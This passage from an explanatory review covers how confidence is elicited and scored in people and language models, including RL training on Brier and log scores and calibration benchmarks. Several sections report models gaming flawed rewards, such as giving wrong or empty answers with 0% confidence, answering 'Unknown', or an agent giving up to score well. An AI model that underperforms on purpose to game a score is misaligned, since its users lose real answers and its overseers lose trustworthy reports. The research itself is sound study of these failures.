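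Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh interface, which had participants click on a slider and showed the true chance in small print, contributed to the false reports. The questions with a true chance of 50% partly support this. With no payoff information, 24% of the Pittsburgh reports were false, against 6% of Healy and Kagel's individual answers, so something other than incentives was producing errors. But all the Pittsburgh participants used the same slider, so it can't by itself explain why those who saw the payoffs did so much worse. Healy and Kagel's easy probability questions also had true chances of 50% and 60%, which leave little room for hedging, while the Pittsburgh effect was strongest at 20% and 80%. They describe their online follow-up as a test of robustness and ask readers not to say that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate.

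Both teams tell participants that honesty maximizes their chance of winning, and both find that the decision screen doesn't need to show payment details. Healy and Kagel would explain the payment only in the instructions. Danz and colleagues suggest coarser questions with larger differences in payoff, such as whether a probability exceeds 30%, though they find it jarring to hide incentives that are supposed to work. Incentives may matter even less online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared lottery-based methods with simply asking, and reports that the lottery methods' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data.

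### Language models that see the payoffs in the prompt

An evaluator can also describe payoffs to a language model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.4 and a wrong answer loses 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 70%. The prompt also asked models for their confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

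After each "I don't know", the researchers made the model guess, so they could tell whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
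| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Simply allowing the model to abstain made it withhold more than half of its right answers. The I-CALM prompt was much more selective, though it did slightly worse than keeping the same number of answers with the highest stated confidence. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it did better than selecting by confidence. Averaged over the three models, the gap between the shares of wrong and right answers withheld was 28.7% larger with I-CALM than with the best alternative that answered the same number of questions.

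GPT-5 mini didn't play this game ideally. If its confidence had been accurate and it had answered only when it was more than 70% confident, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 36% were. It may have overestimated its chances of being right or answered some questions despite lower confidence. We can't tell which from the error rate alone.

When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking for a confidence stopped the model from abstaining too often, and the principles helped it abstain on the right questions. So these models responded to payoffs, unlike those in the earlier study, whose abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. But the payoffs were only described in the prompt, and the model received no points and its parameters didn't change. The theorem therefore applies only to the extent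 that the model acts as if it were maximizing the score.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models under six scoring schemes from education research, using multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks that range from school science to graduate subjects. It compared each scheme's ranking of the models with their ranking by ordinary accuracy, and used a reworded accuracy prompt to measure how much rankings shift from wording alone.

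One scheme, negative marking, is the school-exam rule from the previous section. Abstaining earns 0 points, and a wrong answer to a question with n options loses 1/(n − 1) points. A blind guess scores 0 on average, so abstaining is never better on average than giving the most likely answer. The strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, which was therefore a good strategy. Command-R+ often abstained, which lowered its score unless the answers it would have chosen were worse than blind guesses.

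In confidence-based marking, the model picks an answer and one of three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | above 80% |

Each of the three confidence levels gives a straight line on the graph of expected reward against the probability of being correct. The upper edge of these lines is convex and always rises, so the scheme rewards choosing the most likely answer and reporting confidence in it honestly. It is a coarse version of the reward that combines an answer with its confidence.

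Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models almost the same way accuracy did. Rankings shifted by more than rewording could explain when models had to eliminate wrong options, spread probability over all the options for a Brier score, or keep answering until they were right. The last of these, which lowers the score for each extra attempt, often agreed best with the ranking on LLM Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. A change in ranking can reflect a different ability or a model's difficulty with an unfamiliar format, so it doesn't show that a scheme is more truthful.

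### Stated confidence and underlying belief

The paper also checked whether each model's answers were consistent across formats. The option a model picks under ordinary scoring shouldn't be one it eliminates as wrong, and it should get the most probability when the model spreads probability over the options. Larger models and those that reason before answering were more consistent than smaller models of the same family. When a model's answers conflict across formats, it may have no single belief for an honest report to match.

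Experiments of this kind can't settle whether a model is honest about its confidence, because the experimenters don't give it a known belief to report. If a model states 90% on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it may be sincerely overconfident, or some part of it may represent 60% while its training favors confident language. Its Brier score is the same in both cases. Zong and colleagues say they treat stated confidence only as a signal to test against outcomes, not as a perfect readout of the model's internal uncertainty.

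Good calibration doesn't show that a model's stated confidence matches its internal probability, since the model can learn which numbers fit which kinds of question. Repeating the urn experiment with a model would supply a known probability, but it would mainly test whether the model copies a number from the prompt and whether payoffs distort the copy. Consistency across formats and a sensible response to changing payoffs are better evidence that the stated number guides what the model does. To find out whether the model represents a different probability internally, a developer has to look at its activations as well as its answers.

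## Experiments that train language models on scoring rules

Unlike describing payoffs in a prompt, training on a scoring rule changes a language model's parameters, so the model can learn which stated confidences get the best average score without ever seeing the formula. In the experiments below, this training made stated confidence much more accurate on the kind of question the models were trained on. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects, and some rewards made the models worse at answering.

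### Using a score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question and a program gives each response a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. When answers can be checked, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the training doesn't correct a model for stating 95% confidence in a guess.

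The same reward distorts the probabilities a model gives to a question's options. Suppose one of two options is right 70% of the time. A model that picks that option 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always picks it gets 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that option towards 100%, as the linear score does.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that removes this pressure by subtracting the probability the model gave to the option it picked. Once the model gives the better option 70% and the other 30%, both options earn zero on average, so on average training stops moving the probabilities. The average update follows the slope of the Brier score.

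### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining facts from two paragraphs. Their reward was one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence.

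For comparison, the same model was trained with the right-or-wrong reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. A second 7-billion-parameter model was also trained as a classifier to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and six other datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate science.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier score | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy, six other datasets | Brier score, six others | ECE, six others |
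|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, confidence from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward has a Brier score equal to its error rate, both on HotpotQA (0.37) and on the other datasets (0.46). A model that always stated 100% confidence would also score its error rate, and almost all of this model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 90% and 100%. On the other datasets, training with this reward barely changed accuracy but raised the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.46.

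Accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower with the combined reward, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 questions. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lowering the general level of confidence. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 63% confidence would score 0.23, so only about 0.02 of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21 required telling right answers from wrong ones. The model did learn to do that to some extent, giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) under ordinary training.

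Results with two other models were weaker on this point. With the combined reward, OLMo-2-7B had a Brier score of 0.24 on HotpotQA and Qwen3-8B had 0.28. Both models were about 62% accurate, so stating 62% confidence on every question would also have scored about 0.24. Brier scores improved more clearly on the six other datasets, from 0.48 to 0.22 for OLMo-2 and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3.

Damani's team repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, the combined reward lowered the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the right-or-wrong reward). In one variant, the model was first trained on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, which lowered the Brier score further, to 0.14. But this variant's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training.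 The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The reward improved the Brier score more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its HotpotQA Brier score only from 0.37 to 0.35. The model trained with the combined reward still scored 0.23 when told to skip the analysis, which made its responses less than half as long. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

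### When the reward lowers accuracy

The theory in an earlier section predicts that a model may answer wrongly on purpose if the squared error has more weight than correctness, or if the log score replaces the squared error. Tan and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
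|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Same, with squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This was predicted, because giving up improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is below one half. Some of these models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

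The damage from a flawed reward depends on the questions. Doubling the squared error in the reward barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but cut it to almost zero on a harder set. The log score did no harm when Tan's team reduced its weight to about a fifth. At that weight, a model has an incentive to give up only on answers with less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

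A reward that passes the theoretical test can still lower accuracy. On the harder mathematics set, the model's accuracy on easy problems was 53% with the right-or-wrong reward, 51% with the equally weighted squared error, and 33% with the reward that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The last reward's weak incentive on hard questions or its unlimited penalty for confident errors may have made learning harder.

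### Agents that search or run code

Xuan and colleagues studied agents, which are models that can use tools. They first measured how tools affect overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B. For each dataset, they averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups below.

| Dataset and tool | No tool | Tool offered in the prompt | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
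| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Running code made it less confident, although 87% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong. Xuan's team suggest that a program with a mistake often crashes, which gives the model evidence of the error, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

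They then trained search agents with rewards that included confidence. The best of these cut ECE by up to 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192, for Qwen2.5-3B on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions unlike those it was trained on. The table gives more results for this model.

| Reward | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, Brier score | SimpleQA Verified, accuracy | SimpleQA Verified, Brier score |
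|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 43.1% | 0.519 | 34.8% | 0.587 |
| Minus squared error, equal weight | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Minus squared error, one-third weight | 44.5% | 0.313 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin between right and wrong | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.191 |

The equally weighted reward, which Damani's team used, halved the agent's accuracy on Natural Questions. The resulting model still had by far the best Brier score, because it was usually wrong and stated low confidence in its answers.

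This is consistent with the theorem that the reward favours the most likely answer, because the theorem assumes honest confidence. An answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q earns q(2p − q) on average, which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that is right 43% of the time and always says 95% therefore loses 0.09 per question. It could earn 0.18 by learning to say 43%, but it could also stop the loss immediately by giving up and saying 0%. With the squared error at one-third weight, the same overconfident model earns 0.26 per question, so giving up would lower its reward.

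This may explain why the smaller weight protected accuracy, and it suggests lowering a model's confidence before giving the squared error its full weight. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Damani's model also started out overconfident, with an accuracy of about 40%, and didn't stop trying to answer correctly.

The one-third weight and the margin reward gave similar results, as expected, since the two formulas are closely related. Both kept accuracy at least as high as ordinary training did for this model, but neither made its confidence well calibrated. On Natural Questions, the agent with the margin reward had a Brier score of 0.303, worse than the 0.248 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 45.5%.

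### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to stop the reward from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues trained models with the log score and no point for a right answer. The model first writes its answer, which the training then treats as a fixed part of the question. The training rewards and updates the model only on the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. Without this separation, the reward should in theory teach a model to give wrong answers with 0% confidence.

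This stops the model from improving its score by changing its answer. The researchers also keep the confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1, so no penalty is infinite.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this training reduced the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63.1%. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly better ECE, 0.019, but gave the right answer a higher confidence only 82% of the time. The training could have changed accuracy, because the model uses the same parameters to answer and to state its confidence, but accuracy in four other models moved by less than two points in either direction.

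Damani's team compared the two approaches, using the Brier score as the only reward and starting from a model that ordinary training had already taught to answer. When the reward affected the whole response, accuracy fell to zero and the Brier score was a perfect 0.00, because the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When the reward affected only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.21 reached with the combined reward. The team suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other.

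*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model's stated confidence without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error over all these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model gives a 60% probability to saying "90" and 40% to saying "50", and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. This loss takes account of all the numbers at once, while reinforcement learning would have to try them one at a time.

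Li's group trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. The method's success evidently depends a lot on the model. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even on HotpotQA, Qwen's ECE was still 0.421 after training.

### Training on abstention

A model could instead learn directly when to say "I don't know". *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at ByteDance, first tried this with the penalties described earlier and put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt. The model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even when mistakes carried no penalty.

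The researchers then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the same reward as Damani's. Someone who wants a particular threshold can apply it to the stated confidence afterwards. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. In the table, the last column for each test gives the score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

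| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence | SimpleQA accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.599 | 0.206 | 6.2% | 0.762 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.239 | 5.8% | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.218 | 43.8% | 0.178 | 0.246 |

On BeyondAIME, the small model's confidence was more informative than that of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that was far better at solving the problems. GPT-5's confidence scored barely better than giving the same confidence for every answer would have, while the small model's scored much better. Training on the scoring rule didn't reduce the small model's accuracy, which was 36.1% when it was trained with the right-or-wrong reward instead.

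The researchers also measured confidence using the critic, a second network that their training algorithm already includes. The critic learns to predict the reward of each response by minimizing squared error, which amounts to training on the Brier score when the reward is right-or-wrong. On BeyondAIME, the critic's predictions had a Brier score of 0.141, better than that of the confidence the other model had learned to state. On SimpleQA, they scored 0.525, much worse than the stated confidence.

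### New subjects

Training the small model on mathematics raised the chance that a right answer on SimpleQA had a higher confidence than a wrong one from 56% to 70%. Its smoothed calibration error was still very large, at 0.459. The ByteDance researchers describe calibration as a skill that transfers because this was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.451, which is also very large. The small model answered about one question in seventeen correctly, so a constant confidence of 6% would have given it a Brier score of 0.055 instead of 0.341.

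Other experiments had similar results. Damani's model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other datasets. The version trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28 on other subjects, far better than the 0.49 from ordinary training but worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always saying 50%. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiment, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

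When tested on a new subject, the trained models seem to keep their lower overall confidence and some ability to tell better answers from worse ones, but they don't seem to recognize how hard the subject is. An overconfident model can also appear well calibrated by luck, as one of Damani's did on CommonsenseQA. It always stated between 85% and 100% confidence, and all of the models were right about 90% of the time.

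None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and nearly all used short questions with a checkable answer. Damani's team think a model's size partly determines whether it exploits a flawed reward, so a reward that is harmless for a small model may be harmful for a large one. Xuan and colleagues leave longer tasks, such as writing reports, to future work.

All of these rewards train a model to match its stated confidence to how often it is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a model for stating a confidence close to its internal confidence, which is estimated from how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model that repeats the same mistake nine times out of ten should then state about 90% confidence, whereas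 the Brier score would train it to state a much lower confidence. Because the two goals can conflict, the reward also includes terms for accuracy and for calibration against the truth.

### Confidence during a long task

A single confidence at the end of a long task is of little use to a person who may want to step in earlier. The ByteDance researchers trained a model to state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the step confidences to get an overall one hid overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is a sensible confidence in a wrong solution even though each 80% may be far too high. Using the lowest step confidence instead worked better, with a smoothed calibration error for individual steps of 0.258, compared with 0.311 for multiplication and 0.456 before training.

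In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ask an agent at each step for the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed. Their Trajectory Proper Score applies a proper rule, such as the Brier or log score, to each probability and takes a weighted average. Early steps usually get more weight, because an early warning leaves more time to act. With three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that states 60%, 80% and 90% gets a Brier-based score of 0.095 if the task succeeds and 0.528 if it fails.

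The score is strictly proper as long as the evaluator fixes positive weights in advance, so an agent does best by reporting its true belief at every step. Scoring the average of the confidences doesn't have this property. Suppose an agent correctly believes it has a 90% chance of success at the first of two steps, then makes a mistake that lowers its chance to 50%. If it reports both beliefs honestly, its average is 70% and its expected Brier score is 0.29. If it reports 10% at the second step instead, its average is 50% and its expected score improves to 0.25.

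Raghu and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, an open model. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations, the agent nearly always stated 90%, 95% or 100% confidence. Its average log penalty was 5.66 worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. After recalibration, its penalty was only 0.008 better than the constant forecast's, so the agent's confidence contained almost no information about which runs would succeed. A measure of ranking alone barely changed after recalibration and would not have shown how badly scaled the original numbers were.

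Agents also run out of time, which leaves no outcome to score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the step limit. The unfinished runs were three times as long as the finished ones, yet the agent was about equally confident in both. Counting unfinished runs as failures improved the average log penalty from 0.816 to 0.657, although the agent's forecasts were the same. An evaluator therefore has to report how many runs were cut off and how they were scored.

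Raghu's team use the Trajectory Proper Score only to evaluate agents. If it were the only reward in training, an agent could get a perfect score by giving up at the first step and stating 0% confidence throughout.

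## Observation: benchmarks that report both accuracy and Brier scores

The training experiments changed one thing at a time, such as the reward, so the researchers could tell what caused a change in the scores. Benchmarks compare finished systems that differ in size, training and tools. The results can show how well each system scores and where rankings by accuracy and by Brier score disagree, but not why a system scores well or whether its stated confidence is honest.

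### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, tests a model's confidence in its own answers. Its 200 questions are private to keep them out of training data. ffrench-Constant and colleagues divided them equally among physical puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Fifteen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered every question three times. One volunteer answered each question once, with internet access and a minute per question.

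The table shows some of the results. The last column is the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
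| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The paper's main claim is that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measure calibration with the Brier score, and both models score 0.103. Their unrounded scores differ by less than 0.001, which is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini). By expected calibration error (ECE), the volunteer ranks first, and GPT-5 is marginally ahead of Claude.

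Other results in the paper support the headline better. A smoothed calibration error, which doesn't depend on bins, is 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. Claude's confidence also improves on a constant confidence by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Gemini therefore reaches 0.103 mainly through higher accuracy, and Claude through confidence that better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

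Accuracy and the Brier score rank the fifteen models in much the same order. The rank correlation is 0.91, and no model moves more than three places. Some of the differences would still matter to a buyer. For example, GPT-5 Nano is four points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 but has the better Brier score.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the blind guesser's average. This comparison makes them look worse than they are, because a guesser's outcomes are easier to predict. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, is right on 67% of the questions and scores better than it would by stating 67% every time. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.339 it would have scored with the same accuracy by stating 25% on every question.

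The human result comes from one person, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The accuracy figures are also slightly inconsistent. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the volunteer scored 88% in mathematics, 92% on spatial questions, 56% on word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions. With fifty questions in each category, overall accuracy would be 66%, not 70.5%.

The benchmark compares three versions of GPT-5 that differ only in how much they reason before answering, which is the closest it comes to an experiment. The Brier score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so the change in Brier score came mostly from the stated confidence, but the low-effort score varied by 0.016 between runs. More reasoning may well help, though the scores show no gain beyond the standard setting.

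On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. They may have underestimated how well they could guess, or they may have followed the prompt, which defined 25 as guessing randomly among four options. The scores fit both explanations, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt's framing.

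### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Gemini and Claude reached the same Brier score in different ways. In their June 2026 study of ranking reversals, Yang and colleagues argue against using raw scores to compare the confidence of models that aren't equally accurate, because these scores favour the more accurate of two equally overconfident models.

One study tested eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Some pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the larger the difference in accuracy, the more the raw expected calibration error (ECE) favoured the more accurate model (correlation −0.67, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). This correlation is for ECE, not the Brier score.

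Yang and colleagues then compared the models in three ways that control for accuracy:

- *Instance alignment* keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- *Distribution alignment* keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other model's.
- *Candidate alignment* asks both models to judge the same two answers, one from each model.

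For example, suppose one model is right 90% of the time, stating 95% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Another is right 60% of the time, stating 85% when right and 60% when wrong. Their raw Brier scores are 0.066 and 0.158, so the first model looks much better. Distribution alignment reweights the first model's answers to match the second's 60% accuracy, counting each right answer as two-thirds of an answer and each wrong one as four. This raises the first model's score to 0.258, which is worse than the second's. Its raw score was low despite its high confidence in its mistakes because it made so few of them.

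Reversals like this were common. Among the pairs of small and large models, the share of comparisons that reversed ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the method, the measure and how the researchers obtained the confidence. Among the pairs that differed in reasoning, it reached 65% in one setting, candidate alignment with confidence from repeated sampling. In 72% of 120 comparisons by ECE, at least one of the three methods changed the raw winner.

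Chance probably explains some of these reversals, since a comparison between two similar models can flip easily and each comparison had three opportunities to flip. But when the researchers resampled the questions, the typical reversal held up in 92% of the resamples. Reversals were also much rarer when the two accuracies were within ten points of each other.

#### Should a score reward knowing more?

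The main objection to Yang and colleagues' method is that the Brier score is supposed to reward knowing more. Someone choosing a model will use the answers it gives, and for most users the model that is right 90% of the time will lead to fewer bad decisions. How it would score if it were right only 60% of the time doesn't matter to them. Yang and colleagues don't dispute that raw scores describe a single model well. They offer their method as a companion to those scores, for the narrower question of whether larger models or models that reason more are better at judging their own answers or just better at answering.

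Even for that question, two of the three methods can mislead. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and always says 90%, and a weak one is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, so both are perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment lowers the strong model's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 90%. Its ECE becomes 0.30, and the weak model looks better calibrated. If the strong model also gets right everything the weak one does, instance alignment keeps 70 of every 100 questions, and both models are right on 60 of those 70, or 86%. The strong model's ECE is then 0.04 and the weak one's is 0.26, so the strong model looks better calibrated.

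Both methods select or weight answers by whether they turned out to be right, which nobody knows when stating a confidence. Yang and colleagues say the reweighting is valid on the assumption that a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong answers would stay the same at a different accuracy. An honest model violates this assumption because it would state lower confidence if it expected to be right less often.

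The researchers recommend distribution alignment as the default, but candidate alignment seems the better choice because both models judge the same answers and so face the same outcomes. However, judging a list of candidate answers isn't quite the same task as stating confidence in one's own answer, and models may favour answers they wrote. The researchers tested only open models, and they leave for later work whether their adjusted rankings predict which model is more useful to a person deciding which answers to trust.

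#### The Balanced Brier Score

Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) proposed a different score in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* because of a similar concern. They trained small and large language models to sort texts into categories and compared them with logistic regression, an older statistical method with a reputation for good calibration. The language models classified better but were markedly overconfident. ECE and the Brier score still sometimes rated them as better calibrated than logistic regression, because their right answers far outnumbered their overconfident mistakes.

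A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.049, but its average score on its mistakes alone is 0.98. The Balanced Brier Score evens out the contributions of right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. The language models' confidence was substantially worse by this measure, which agrees with their calibration curves.

Giving right and wrong answers more equal weight in the Brier score is useful for finding overconfident mistakes, but it would be risky as a target. With exactly equal weight, a model that knew it was right 95% of the time would get the best score by stating 50% confidence. Developers who want to know how a model behaves when it is wrong could report its average confidence on wrong answers alongside the ordinary Brier score.

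### Event forecasts: KalshiBench

When systems forecast events in the world, they all face the same outcomes, so the problem of unequal accuracy goes away. Nel's KalshiBench, which has 300 market questions, is one of the few such benchmarks to publish both accuracy and Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first on both, but the two rankings of the other systems have little in common.

| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by Brier score | Brier score | Average confidence minus accuracy |
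|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.227 | 4.5 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 2 | 4 | 0.347 | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 3 | 0.346 | 16.0 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 4 | 5 | 0.433 | 14.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.339 | 9.4 points |

DeepSeek is the least accurate model but has the second-best Brier score. The models' accuracies span five points, and with 300 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points. The Brier scores of the three models in the middle differ by only 0.008. Repeating the test with new questions could easily change the rankings on both measures.

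The Brier column is also probably affected by the misreading described earlier, in which confidence in a "no" was scored as confidence in a "yes". GPT-5.2's published accuracy and F1 score suggest that this happened on about 230 of the 300 questions.

The last column of the table avoids most of this problem because Nel's average confidence counts a 20 as 80% confidence in a no. By that measure, GPT-5.2 is overconfident by about 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3. Nel concludes that extended reasoning made calibration worse because GPT-5.2 had by far the worst ECE, 0.395. That conclusion doesn't follow if the ECE comes largely from a misunderstanding about what the number meant.

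### Event forecasts: Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena is larger, with 1,367 resolved events and results for 23 model versions by October 2025. Its published table has no accuracy column, because Yang and Mahns's team reject accuracy as a measure for events that involve chance. Readers therefore can't use the table to check whether accuracy would have ranked the models differently. They can compare the Brier score, ECE and the average payout from betting a dollar on each market according to the model's forecast.

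| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Payout per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.959 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.982 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | 0.884 |

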